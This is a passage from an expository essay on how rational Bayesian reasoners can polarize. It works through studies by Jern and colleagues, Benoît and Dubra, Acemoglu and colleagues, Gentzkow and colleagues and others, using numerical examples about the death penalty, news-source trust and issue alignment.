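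Jern, Chang and Kemp give a political example in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the work. Two economists are considering a bill during a recession. One is 90% sure more government spending would help the economy, and the other is 90% sure it would not. An independent study finds that the bill would probably increase spending. With the paper's probabilities, the first economist's confidence that the bill will improve the economy rises from 0.66 to 0.79, while the second's falls from 0.34 to 0.21. Both accept the study, but they disagree about what spending does.

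### When divergence is possible

To find out which situations allow this, Jern and colleagues drew various situations as *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each diagram contains a hypothesis H and some data D, and most contain a third factor V. The people in the model agree on the arrows and all the probabilities attached to them. They may disagree only about the starting variables, which have no arrows leading into them.

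In one family of networks, every path from a starting variable to the data passes through the hypothesis. People whose beliefs fit such a network can never move in opposite directions after seeing the same data. Suppose Ann and Ben's different views of human nature affect how plausible they find deterrence, but have no other bearing on what result they expect from a study of it. They then have different priors but the same likelihood ratio.

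In the other family, at least one path to the data goes around the hypothesis. There are three such networks:

- V is a separate cause of the data, as the colours are in the chess game.
- V affects both the hypothesis and what data to expect if the hypothesis is true.
- V affects both the hypothesis and the data, which have no direct link. For example, the identity of the strongest candidate affects both which party wins an election and what the polls show.

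Jern and colleagues use the second of these networks to explain a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and people with weaker beliefs became less certain. In the model, someone with a Christian worldview expects that if Christianity is true, believers will face frequent challenges, while someone with a secular worldview expects few. A challenge then raises a typical believer's probability that Christianity is true from 0.82 to 0.87 and lowers a typical sceptic's from 0.18 to 0.14.

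These results contradict a common view among psychologists that people are irrational to move apart after mixed evidence but reasonable to move towards each other. On a yes-or-no question, both kinds of movement require one person's likelihood ratio to be above 1 and the other's below 1, so a network that allows one also allows the other.

Divergence doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities either. Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the three networks, 20,000 times in each simulation, and divergence occurred in 5% to 12% of trials. But because the probabilities were random, the simulations can't show how often real political arguments have this structure.

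### Explaining the death-penalty results without bias

Jern and colleagues offer two explanations of the Stanford results. In one, students think that most experts disagree with them, and suspect that researchers tend to find what experts already believe. Ann, for example, thinks there is a 0.8 chance that deterrence is real but only a 0.2 chance that the experts believe in it. Ben's two probabilities are the reverse. Both assume that a study reaches the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong.

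The chance of getting one study on each side, as they did, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so the conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are wrong. Ann thinks that if the experts are wrong, the death penalty probably deters murder, so her probability that it does rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Ben draws the opposite conclusion, also as a probable one, and his falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

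The model also fits the students' reactions to the result cards. A single study that finds deterrence multiplies Ann's odds by 3.2 and Ben's by 1.95, and one that finds none divides Ann's by 1.95 and Ben's by 3.2. Each therefore moves further after a result that supports their view, as the students did. The model gets one reaction wrong. It predicts that supporters who read the favourable study first would become less convinced of deterrence after the unfavourable one, but they became slightly more convinced. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so the increase may have been due to chance.

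The other explanation doesn't require anyone to distrust experts. In a simple example, the effect of the death penalty has four possible strengths, from very weak to very strong, and people call it a deterrent if the strength is in the upper half. A study finds the true strength 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One study finds a very weak effect and another a very strong one. Ann initially gives the four strengths, from weakest to strongest, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so she thinks the weak result is probably wrong. After both studies, her probability that the death penalty is a deterrent rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Ben starts with the same four probabilities in reverse order, and his probability falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

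The theorem by Baliga and colleagues still holds, because Ann has also become more confident that the effect is very weak. The divergence appears because the question reduces four possible answers to two.

Ann has done what Lord and colleagues called a sin. Her belief in a strong effect gave her grounds to doubt the weak result, and that doubt then strengthened her belief. Bayes' rule permits her to discount the weak study but not to ignore it. If she had counted only the strong study, her probability would have risen to 0.96 instead of 0.85. The students may have made that mistake. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out either explanation, because nobody asked the students what they were assuming.

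### Why whole groups would move apart

Other writers had reached similar conclusions in different ways. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Probability Theory* (2003), showed that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same announcement if they disagree about whether the speaker is honest. *Diverging Opinions* (2012), by the economists James Andreoni and Tymofiy Mylovanov, studied people who form an opinion on one question from information about two.

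Dixit and Weibull's *Political polarization* (2007) begins with failed government policies, after which some citizens call for a reversal and others for a stronger version. Suppose a city hires a moderate number of extra police officers and crime doesn't fall. That result was unlikely if a moderate number was right, but likely if the city needed either many extra officers or none. People who leaned towards either extreme can now become more confident in it. However, a later theorem by Baliga and colleagues implies that if everyone agrees on the likelihoods, only the averages or medians of people's beliefs can move apart in such a case.

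*Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) points out that explaining how two people can diverge is not enough. Its main example is an experiment published in 1991 by the psychologist Scott Plous. Participants read about an actual incident in which a false alarm put American forces on higher readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials realised the mistake. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became less convinced.

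Either reaction is reasonable. Someone who thinks safeguards matter most will be reassured that they worked, and someone who thinks the main warning system matters most will be alarmed that it failed. But if beliefs about which matters most were unrelated to views on deterrence, some supporters would be alarmed and some opponents reassured, and the two groups would not diverge on average. Plous concluded that people interpreted the story to suit their existing views.

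Benoît and Dubra have a different explanation. Most participants already knew about the false alarm and had formed their opinions partly from incidents like it. Those who cared most about safeguards had therefore tended to become supporters before the experiment began, and another similar story strengthened their support.

In their death penalty example, the third factor is why places adopt it. If places adopt it because murder is about to rise, the murder rate would have gone up in 80% of them without it. If they adopt it for unrelated political reasons, the rate would have gone up in only 10%. If the death penalty works, it turns one in ten of those rises into a fall. Ann and Ben both start with a 50% probability that it works, but Ann gives a 17.1% chance that places adopt it because murder is about to rise, while Ben gives only 1.3%.

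A study then reports that murder rose in one place that adopted the death penalty and fell in another. If most such places were already heading for a rise, the fall is surprising and suggests that the death penalty worked. If most were already heading for a fall, the rise is surprising and suggests that it didn't. A second study reports the same result for two other places.

| Probability that the death penalty deters murder | Ann | Ben |
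|---|---|---|
| Before the studies | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After the first study | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| After the second study | 53.0% | 46.2% |

The first study separates people according to their beliefs about adoption, and the second moves them further apart. In a large population like this, everyone above 48.5% after the first study moves up after the second, and everyone below it moves down. An experimenter who first met these people between the two studies would see believers and doubters each strengthen their views after reading the same mixed evidence.

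In Benoît and Dubra's model, people have a common prior and their beliefs eventually converge, although groups can keep moving apart for some time first. A long record of murder rates would show whether they rise in most places that adopt the death penalty or in about one in ten, so the evidence gradually settles the third factor too. In the chess example, the evidence never settled the third factor. Whether a third factor can cause persistent disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary news reveals anything about it.

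### Tests with invented diseases

To test whether people diverge when they should, Jern and colleagues needed a question on which participants had no background beliefs of their own. They recruited 417 people online and asked them which of four invented diseases a patient had. The diseases were divided into two classes of two. A chart showed how common each disease was, and one class was more common than the other.

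Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the first test indicated the most common disease in the common class and the second indicated the least common disease in the rare class. The second result was probably an error, so participants should have become more certain of the common class, and two people who had seen charts favouring opposite classes should have diverged. In another condition, the tests indicated the other two diseases, and participants should have become less certain. In a control condition, the tests indicated only the two classes, so the results cancelled out.

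Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 American adults. In the original experiment, Jern and colleagues reminded some participants that the two tests couldn't both be right. The table compares those participants' results with the new ones.

| | Jern and colleagues | Gelpí and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More certain, when this was correct | 43% | 44.8% |
| More certain, control condition | 22% | 30.5% |
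| Less certain, when this was correct | 63% | 52.7% |
| Less certain, control condition | 39% | 27.6% |

In both experiments, people were more likely to strengthen their beliefs when Bayes' rule required it, but most people in that condition still didn't. Among the participants whom Jern and colleagues did not remind, the most common response was to become less certain (40%).

The size of the changes is less favourable to the theory. Gelpí and colleagues found that average certainty in the condition that should have produced divergence changed by 2.3 points more than in the control condition, on a scale from −100 to +100, with a standard error of 5.7. The difference was 32 points in the condition where participants should have become less certain. More people moved in the correct direction in the divergence condition, but their movements must have been small or offset by large ones the other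 way.

Gelpí and colleagues compared computer models and found that the best fit was one that tracks only two possibilities at a time. Such a learner diverges less than an ideal Bayesian does. In a second study of 1,206 people, they told half of them that one of the possible answers would raise their taxes. This had no significant effect on how people updated, and the average shift towards greater certainty was again no larger than in the control condition.

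These experiments are good evidence that prior beliefs can change how people interpret contradictory results. The participants diverged less than they should have, so the experiments only weakly support the claim that careful reasoning produces large divergences in practice. However, the participants had only a few minutes to think about diseases they had never heard of, while partisans have years to think about what political news implies.

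### Whether a third factor can excuse anything

Someone with enough imagination can invent a background belief that makes almost any divergence rational. Jern and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that some behaviour is irrational regardless of what people believe. A gambler who becomes more confident after every spin that a roulette wheel favours red, whatever colour comes up, cannot be following Bayes' rule. Experimenters can also control the background beliefs, as in the disease experiments, and check whether each person's belief changed in the direction Bayes' rule requires.

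On real political questions, researchers can instead measure the background beliefs separately. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), an earlier draft by Benoît and Dubra, describes a study in which Plous asked participants whether safeguards or the main system mattered more for safety. As a Bayesian explanation predicts, those who chose safeguards became more confident in nuclear deterrence after reading about the false alarm, while those who chose the main system became less confident.

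Plous drew the opposite conclusion from the same answers. He thought supporters decided that safeguards were important because they wanted to go on believing in deterrence. A correlation between the two beliefs can't show which came first. The same problem arises with his finding that opponents of nuclear power were more likely to think the Chernobyl accident relevant to the United States. People may have judged its relevance to suit their views, or formed their views because of its relevance.

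Benoît and Dubra suggest a better test, giving people mixed evidence of an unfamiliar kind. If people interpret everything to suit themselves, supporters and opponents should still move apart. If their opinions came from honest reasoning about familiar evidence, there is no reason to expect their reactions to unfamiliar evidence to line up with those opinions. Benoît and Dubra point out that Miller and colleagues found no divergence between groups on affirmative action, where the arguments seemed to be new to participants. This supports their theory, but they admit that the experiments were not designed to test it and that other interpretations are possible.

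A stronger test would measure the background belief before people see the evidence, and preferably before they know which political question it bears on. If that belief still predicted which way each person's opinion moved, it would be much harder to argue that people had adopted the belief to protect their politics.

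## Disagreement about which sources to trust

People interpret nearly all political news in light of a background belief about how reliable the source is. Most people cannot check a burglary figure themselves, so they depend on someone else's report. They also judge the source partly by what it reports, so they are learning about the issue and the source at the same time.

### One newspaper, two unknowns

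Suppose a local newspaper regularly publishes verdicts on whether the policing scheme is working. Ben, who supports the scheme, gives it a 0.8 probability of working, and Ann, who opposes it, gives it 0.2. Both think there is a 0.5 chance that the newspaper is honest, in which case its verdicts are right 90% of the time, and a 0.5 chance that it is slanted, in which case it reports failure 90% of the time whether or not the scheme is working.

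Over the years, 90% of the verdicts on the scheme are unfavourable. An honest newspaper covering a successful scheme would have published mostly favourable verdicts, so Ann and Ben can rule out that combination. The other three combinations all predict the record they have seen.

| | Ben before | Ben after | Ann before | Ann after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme works, newspaper honest | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
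| Scheme works, newspaper slanted | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Scheme fails, newspaper honest | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Scheme fails, newspaper slanted | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Ben's probability that the scheme works settles at 0.67 and Ann's at 0.11, so the gap between them has narrowed from 60 points to 56. Further verdicts won't change either probability because of an identification failure: all three surviving explanations give those verdicts the same probability.

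The first unfavourable verdict causes nearly all the movement, taking Ben to 0.69 and Ann to 0.12. The whole record can only halve the odds that the scheme works, however many more unfavourable verdicts arrive. A failing scheme was certain to produce such a record, while a working one would produce it only if the newspaper was slanted. The likelihood ratio for the entire series is therefore the initial probability of a slant, which was 0.5. If Ben had been 95% sure that the newspaper was slanted, he would have ended at 0.79.

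If 90% of the verdicts had been favourable, both people would have become certain that the scheme was working, because only an honest newspaper and a successful scheme could have explained that result. They still disagree only because the news was unfavourable and they suspected that the newspaper might be biased against the scheme.

Ann and Ben now also disagree about the newspaper. Both began with a probability of 0.5 that it is honest, but Ben's has fallen to 0.17 and Ann's only to 0.44. An interviewer who met them now might assume that Ben, a supporter, had always distrusted the newspaper and that Ann, an opponent, had always half trusted it.

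### Agreeing about the next report

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds here, since Ann and Ben both expect 90% of future verdicts to be unfavourable. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people usually care about the policy itself, not future reports about it.

The basic model has two possible states of the world, A and B, and two signals, a and b. In the standard version, everyone knows how often each signal appears in each state. For example, signal a might appear 75% of the time in state A and 25% in state B. In the long run, people can then learn the state from the share of signals that are a.

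Acemoglu and colleagues find that the learner in this version becomes certain of A even if the share settles at 60%, which should be impossible in either state. Because 60% is closer to 75% than to 25%, the learner settles on A and blames the shortfall on bad luck for ever. A real person would start to question the signals. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country may suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it in every building, they will suspect their instruments.

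To allow for such doubts, Acemoglu and colleagues give each person a spread of probability over how often a might appear in each state. Write ρ for the long-run share of a signals, and f for the probability density that a person initially gave to that share in each state. After endless signals,

final odds of A = prior odds of A × f(ρ in state A) / f(ρ in state B)

An infinite series of reports thus counts as one piece of evidence, and two people can each assign it a different likelihood ratio.

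### How a small doubt can matter

Ann and Ben each had a large doubt about the newspaper, 50%, but even a tiny doubt can leave more than a tiny disagreement. Suppose Ben starts at 2/3 and Ann at 1/3, and both are 99% sure that the newspaper is honest and accurate. Ben thinks its accuracy is within half a percentage point of 76%, and Ann thinks it is within half a percentage point of 74%. Each leaves a 1% chance that its verdicts are worthless, in which case any share of favourable verdicts is equally likely. The actual share of favourable verdicts turns out to be 76%.

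| Verdicts so far | Ben | Ann | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

At first Ann cannot tell 76% from 74%, so she learns from the verdicts just as Ben does. After 20,000 verdicts, chance can no longer explain the difference. She decides that the newspaper is not the accurate one she had in mind and falls back on the possibility that its verdicts are worthless, which returns her to her original opinion. The gap between her opinion and Ben's is now twice its original size.

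Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has some nearby version like this. However small the doubt, it can take a form that leaves a substantial permanent disagreement, and both people can be almost certain in advance that they will end up disagreeing. Each expects to learn the truth, but also expects the signals to follow a pattern that the other person will find baffling.

The theorem shows that some small doubts have this effect, and Ann's are of an unusual kind. Most people in her position would conclude that the newspaper was 76% accurate. She cannot, because her probability drops abruptly at the edge of her range. With smoother doubts, the result depends on the *tails* of the distribution, or how quickly probability falls with distance from the best guess.

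Suppose Ben expects the newspaper to be 90% accurate, Ann expects 60%, and 90% of its verdicts on the scheme are favourable. If the scheme works, Ann's guess about the newspaper's accuracy was 30 points too low. If it fails, she was 50 points out, because she expected only 40% of verdicts to be favourable. If her uncertainty about the accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smaller error is about 3,000 times as probable as the larger one, so Ann, like Ben, becomes nearly certain that the scheme works. This ratio would be even larger if she had been surer of her guess.

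If her probability instead falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is only (50/30)², or about 2.8, however sure she was. Starting from 0.5, she would end at 0.74 and stay there. Tails this heavy make sense for someone unsure how far wrong an outlet could be, but they do little to keep opinions divided when people roughly agree about its accuracy. With best guesses of 76% and 74%, Ann would have ended above 0.99.

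Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people with similar standard models will agree for any chosen length of time before diverging, provided the doubt is small enough. In the table, this middle period of agreement lasts for thousands of verdicts, and the scheme would probably have ended by then. Tiny doubts about sources therefore don't explain the disputes in today's surveys well. Large doubts, like the 50% doubt in the first example, take effect almost immediately.

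### A bias of unknown size

In Suen's model, the source's slant can be of any size. Each report is the sum of three things:

report = true quantity + bias + random error

Averaging many reports removes the random error. It leaves the true quantity plus the bias, and no number of further reports will separate them. A person's final estimate is

initial guess + w × (average report − initial guess − expected bias)

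where w is the share of any surprise that the person puts down to the quantity itself. If the person thinks that the bias has nothing to do with the truth, w is the variance of their belief about the quantity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of their belief about the bias.

Suppose, as in the averaging model, that Ann expects a 0% cut in burglary and Ben expects 12%, each with a variance of 16. Both expect the newspaper to be unbiased, but their estimates of its bias also have a variance of 16, so w is one half. If the newspaper's reports average 6%, Ann settles at 3% and Ben at 9%, as they did in that model after a single study. Ann concludes that the newspaper exaggerates the cut by 3 percentage points, and Ben concludes that it understates the cut by 3.

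They can also diverge permanently. Suppose Ben guesses 8% and expects a newspaper to understate the effect by 6 points, while Ann guesses 4% and expects the same newspaper to overstate it by 6. Ben therefore expects reports of 2%, and Ann expects reports of 10%. When the reports average 6%, that is higher than Ben expected, so he moves up to 10%, and lower than Ann expected, so she moves down to 2%. If the newspaper is in fact unbiased, the true figure is 6% and both have moved away from it. In the model with a trusted source, everyone moves towards the report, but here people move up or down depending on whether the report is higher or lower than they expected from that source.

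Suen also describes "defiant" learners, who respond to good news by becoming more pessimistic. Someone who reads a glowing report about a vaccine may suspect hype and believe that hype is greatest when a vaccine works badly. Readers react this way only if they expect a strong link between bias and bad results, and are more uncertain about the bias than about the vaccine. In a simulated population of 200 people, the variance of opinions fell from 0.505 to 0.365 when people expected no such link, but rose to 0.675 when they expected a correlation of −0.65. Suen does not estimate how many real readers are defiant, so the simulation only shows what would happen if they were common.

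### How trust becomes partisan

Suen takes people's expectations about bias as given. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) propose an explanation for partisan trust. In their model, the news covers a new question each period, and nobody ever sees the right answers. People judge a source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning and experience. For example, they may compare its reports on climate change with the weather they remember.

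This reasoning is only loosely related to the truth, and it leans slightly towards the person's own side. The person is certain that it doesn't lean at all. In the long run, their trust in a source, meaning their estimate of how closely its reports correlate with the truth, is

trust = α + (b × β) / a

Here α is the source's true accuracy, measured as its correlation with the truth, and β is its bias, measured as its correlation with the conservative position. The letters a and b stand for the accuracy and bias of the person's own reasoning.

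In one example, a conservative has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and a liberal has the same a but b = −0.1. A neutral source has an accuracy of 0.7, and a conservative source has an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5.

| | Conservative's trust | Liberal's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conservative source | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The conservative now trusts the partisan source more than the better one. The small lean has a large effect because the formula divides it by a, which measures how well the person reasons. Even a perfect source agrees only weakly with the conclusions of someone who reasons poorly, so that person takes slight extra agreement as a sign of great accuracy. If both people reasoned well, with a = 0.8, the conservative's trust in the conservative source would be 0.56 and the other person's would be 0.44.

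When people also know where the parties stand on each question, they come to see an unbiased source as slanted towards the other side. Reading a wide range of sources may not help, because people still use their own reasoning to decide how much weight each one deserves. Gentzkow and colleagues find that wider reading makes the disagreement worse in some cases.

These learners use Bayes' rule but give zero probability to their own bias, so their priors exclude the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues show that the results still hold if people admit to a small bias. Their model explains how a small bias grows but assumes that the bias exists, for which they cite psychological research on motivated reasoning and selective memory.

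### Other people as sources

Friends and colleagues are sources too, and disagreement with them is evidence about their reliability. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the scheme has failed. She meets two strangers and thinks each is equally likely to be well informed, and so right 90% of the time, or just guessing, and so right half the time. The first tells her that the scheme works. Well-informed people would rarely say so if she is right, so her probability that he is well informed falls to 26%. The second says that the scheme has failed, and her probability that he is well informed rises to 62%. When they later tell her about something else, she should give the second stranger's word a likelihood ratio of about 3.0 and the first's only about 1.5.

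Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) simulated groups of Bayesian agents who tell each other what they think about a single claim. The groups polarised under a broad range of conditions, although the researchers had expected them to converge, or at least not to polarise. They suspect that the way the model defines trust may be part of the explanation. They also suggest that Bayesian agents do not respond to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about the quality of one's own thinking, such as the discovery that other careful people disagree.

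In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall simulate scientists who are programmed to distrust colleagues who disagree with them. The scientists test two rival treatments and share their results, but each gives less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. If the discounting is heavy enough, the community can split permanently into a group that is confident in the better treatment and a group that no longer listens to the first group.

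When people distrust evidence from those who disagree with them, moderates do not necessarily keep the community from splitting. Suppose people ignore anyone whose probability for a claim differs from their own by more than 0.5, and Ann is at 0.2, Carl at 0.5 and Ben at 0.8. Ann ignores Ben from the start. Carl finds Ben's results convincing and moves to 0.75, so Ann now ignores him too. She stops learning from them because she rejects their data as well as their opinions. If she doubted only Ben's opinions, she would still learn from his measurements.

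### Partisan trust in the news

American partisans trust different news sources. Ad Fontes Media (2025), a firm that rates news outlets for bias, published some of the Pew Research Center's figures on 30 of these sources.

| Outlet | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 52% | 20% |
| The New York Times | 49% | 16% |
| Associated Press | 47% | 16% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 37% | 21% |
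| The Daily Wire | 3% | 14% |
| Breitbart | 1% | 10% |

In a 2020 Pew survey that Gentzkow and colleagues cite, Democrats tended to trust most of the 30 news outlets covered, while Republicans tended to be more distrustful. 75% of conservative Republicans trusted Fox News, and 77% of liberal Democrats distrusted it. A low trust figure doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust an outlet, since some may never have heard of it.

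Many people are also suspicious of the news in general. In a Gallup and Knight Foundation survey reported by Fortune (2023), 55% of respondents saw a great deal of political bias in news coverage, and distrust had risen especially sharply among independents over the previous five years. Doubts as large as the one in the newspaper example are therefore realistic.

### An experiment on trust in climate scientists

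*Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) tested how people respond to a message when they may distrust its source. Cook and Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians in 2013. They told a randomly chosen part of each sample that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then asked everyone about the climate, climate scientists and free markets.

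People took in the message. The average estimate of agreement among scientists was 57% without it and 91% with it. In Australia, the message raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among supporters of free markets. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets who had seen the message accepted human-caused warming less than similar people who had not. They also trusted climate scientists less, so the message seems to have changed their opinion of the scientists as well.

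Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to these answers, with support for free markets influencing both trust in scientists and belief in warming. They estimated that if human-caused warming were false and scientists untrustworthy, the probability that scientists would still agree on it was 0.84 for the American sample and 0.48 for the Australian one. An American who already suspected a hoax or groupthink would therefore have more or less expected a consensus anyway.

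This explains why the message might not persuade such people, but it doesn't fully explain why their belief would fall. Their belief falls only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, which means they thought a consensus was less probable if the warming was real than if it wasn't. Someone who thinks scientists would collude over an imaginary crisis has no obvious reason to expect less agreement about a real one. The 0.84 is also an estimate from fitting the network to the data, and nobody asked participants whether they expected collusion.

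The evidence for the fall is fairly weak. The difference between the countries in the message's effect on free-market supporters narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on acceptance of warming (p = 0.060) and narrowly met it on the share of climate trends that people attributed to humans (p = 0.042).

### Is distrust a cause or a result?

In the newspaper example, distrust both sustains disagreement and results from it. Ann and Ben began with the same doubt about the newspaper, and that doubt stopped the evidence from bringing them together. Their disagreement about the scheme later led them to trust the newspaper to different degrees. A survey that finds partisans trusting different outlets therefore can't show that this difference caused their other disagreements.

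Experiments can separate the two directions. In 2018 the Knight Foundation and Gallup showed people articles from Vox, The New York Times, the Associated Press, Fox News and Breitbart, with or without the outlet's name. News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) reports that people trusted the articles less when they knew the source. The articles were the same, so the outlets' reputations must have caused the difference. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* describes an experiment that supports the other direction. Readers' own political bias distorted their ratings of news content, and the people who most distrusted the media tended to be the most biased.

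The two effects can reinforce each other. Someone who dislikes a report trusts the outlet less and then gives its next report less weight.

### Checking the source

An independent check on a source might help people agree when their disagreement comes from doubt about that source. Suppose the newspaper also published ten verdicts on an older scheme that Ann and Ben both know was a success. If nine of them were favourable, an honest newspaper is about 43 million times as probable as a slanted one. Ann and Ben can then trust its verdicts on the new scheme, and both become nearly certain that the new scheme has failed.

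If nine of the ten were unfavourable, the check shows just as clearly that the newspaper is slanted. Its verdicts on the new scheme are then worthless, so Ben goes back to 0.8 and Ann to 0.2, slightly further apart than they were before the check. They will agree about the newspaper, but they need a more reliable newspaper to agree about the scheme.

In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, people who check sources against their own reasoning eventually learn exactly how accurate each source is, even if that reasoning is very noisy, as long as it is unbiased. The noise averages out over many issues. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that disagreement is generally small when everyone follows the same unbiased source, even if the people are biased.

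In politics, finding a check that both sides accept is the difficult part. Ann and Ben needed an older scheme whose success neither disputed, and they had to assume that the newspaper was equally honest about both schemes. An outlet can report the weather and football results honestly but slant its election coverage. Official vote counts would be a good test of that coverage, but only for people who trust the officials who counted the votes.

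## How evidence that links issues can push camps apart

Most sources report on many subjects. Someone who stops trusting scientists because of what they say about vaccines has less reason to believe them about the climate, so one disagreement can lead to another. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) uses these two subjects to illustrate how opinions on apparently unrelated questions could become correlated among people who reason perfectly.

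Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that a new vaccine is safe, and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that scientists are reliable. Reliable scientists would judge the vaccine correctly 90% of the time, while unreliable ones would call it safe half the time, whether or not it is. Ann and Ben also agree that the probability of human-caused warming is 90% if scientists are reliable and 40% if they aren't. Scientists then announce that the vaccine is safe.

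| | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is safe | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Scientists are reliable | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Humans are warming the climate | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The announcement brought Ann and Ben closer together on vaccines. Although it wasn't about the climate, it also pushed them apart on that issue, where they had previously agreed.

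### Two issues with matching answers

Danenberg shows that two people can diverge on every issue at once, even if they trust the evidence completely. In the simplest example there are two issues, economic policy and immigration policy, and the best policy on each is either "low" (liberal) or "high" (conservative). Ann leans towards low on both and Ben towards high on both. They then learn that the best policies are either both low or both high, but they learn nothing about which.

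| Economic policy, immigration policy | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Low, high | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| High, low | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| High, high | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Total for low on economic policy** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| **Total for low on immigration policy** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Ann and Ben had each given the matching cases a total probability of 1/2, so ruling out the other cases doubles the probability of each matching case. The gap between them on each issue grows from 25 percentage points to 50.

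Ann and Ben diverge because each uses an opinion about one issue as the background belief for interpreting the evidence about the other. In the chess example, the background belief was about who was playing White. Ann thinks the answers had a 3/5 chance of matching if low is right on economic policy, but only a 1/3 chance if high is right. Her likelihood ratio in favour of low is therefore 1.8, while Ben's is 0.56.

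The effect can be much larger with more issues. Suppose someone gives the answer "low" a probability of 0.6 on each of ten issues and regards the issues as unrelated. On learning that all ten have the same answer, this person's odds on "low" rise from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98 on every issue. Someone who started at 0.4 on each issue and learned the same thing would drop to 0.02.

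People with mixed opinions have to give them up when they learn that the answers on two issues match. Suppose Carl's probability for low is 0.7 on economic policy and 0.4 on immigration, and he thinks the issues are unrelated. Learning that the answers match changes his probability for low to 0.61 on both. Once everyone has learned this, each person's probability for low is the same on one issue as on the other, so issue alignment across the population is perfect.

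### Why more evidence may not help

This disagreement can last forever. If a new report arrives every year and its contents depend only on whether the two answers match, Ann and Ben will eventually become certain that the answers match. But low-low and high-high predict exactly the same reports, so the reports can never distinguish between them. Danenberg proves that each of them will end up with the beliefs they would have held if someone had told them which cases fit the evidence.

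Danenberg also works out three conditions that the cases that remain possible must meet for two people to diverge permanently on both of two issues, where each issue may have more than two positions.

- *Spanning*: the surviving cases must include the lowest and highest positions on each issue, and so must the eliminated ones.
- *Balance*: the evidence must not point clearly to low or high positions overall. More exactly, if one draws a dividing line on each issue, it must never turn out that every case below both lines survives and every case above both is eliminated, or the reverse.
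- *Non-compensation*: there must be no pair of dividing lines for which every surviving case is above one line and below the other.

With two positions on each issue, only the two matching cases meet all three conditions. If Ann and Ben had learned only that high-high was false, both would have moved towards low on each issue, Ann to 0.71 and Ben to 0.60. If they had learned that the answers did not match, both would have moved to 0.50. With more positions, other kinds of evidence can also make people diverge, including evidence that reduces alignment.

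Danenberg compares the balance condition to journalists' habit of covering both sides, and cites Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of how the tobacco industry exploited that habit to prolong the controversy over smoking. The comparison is loose, because coverage of a single question doesn't link two issues. But evidence that clearly favoured one side would end the disagreement in the model too.

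The larger the divergence, the less likely it seems beforehand. Suppose Ann and Ben each give the mixed cases a total probability of δ, and their odds between the two matching cases are as before. Learning that the answers match then widens the gap by δ/2. In the example, δ is 1/2, so the gap grows by 25 points. If they had been 90% sure that the answers matched, δ would be 1/10 and the gap would grow by only 5 points.

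### What Bayesians still cannot do

Ann and Ben diverged on each issue but moved in the same direction on every combination. Both became more confident of low-low and of high-high. In the long run this always happens, because everyone's probability rises for each surviving combination and falls for each eliminated one. Two people in this model therefore cannot diverge permanently over whether the high position is right on both issues.

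Evidence that links two issues can push camps apart temporarily. Suppose a report is certain to appear if low-low is true, has a 1/2 chance of appearing if high-high is true, and never appears in the mixed cases. If Ann gives low-low a probability of 0.80, high-high 0.10 and each mixed case 0.05, the report lowers her probability for high-high from 0.10 to 0.06. If Ben gives low-low 0.05, high-high 0.65 and each mixed case 0.15, it raises his probability for high-high from 0.65 to 0.87. But such reports are more likely if low-low is true than if high-high is, so enough of them would bring Ann and Ben together.

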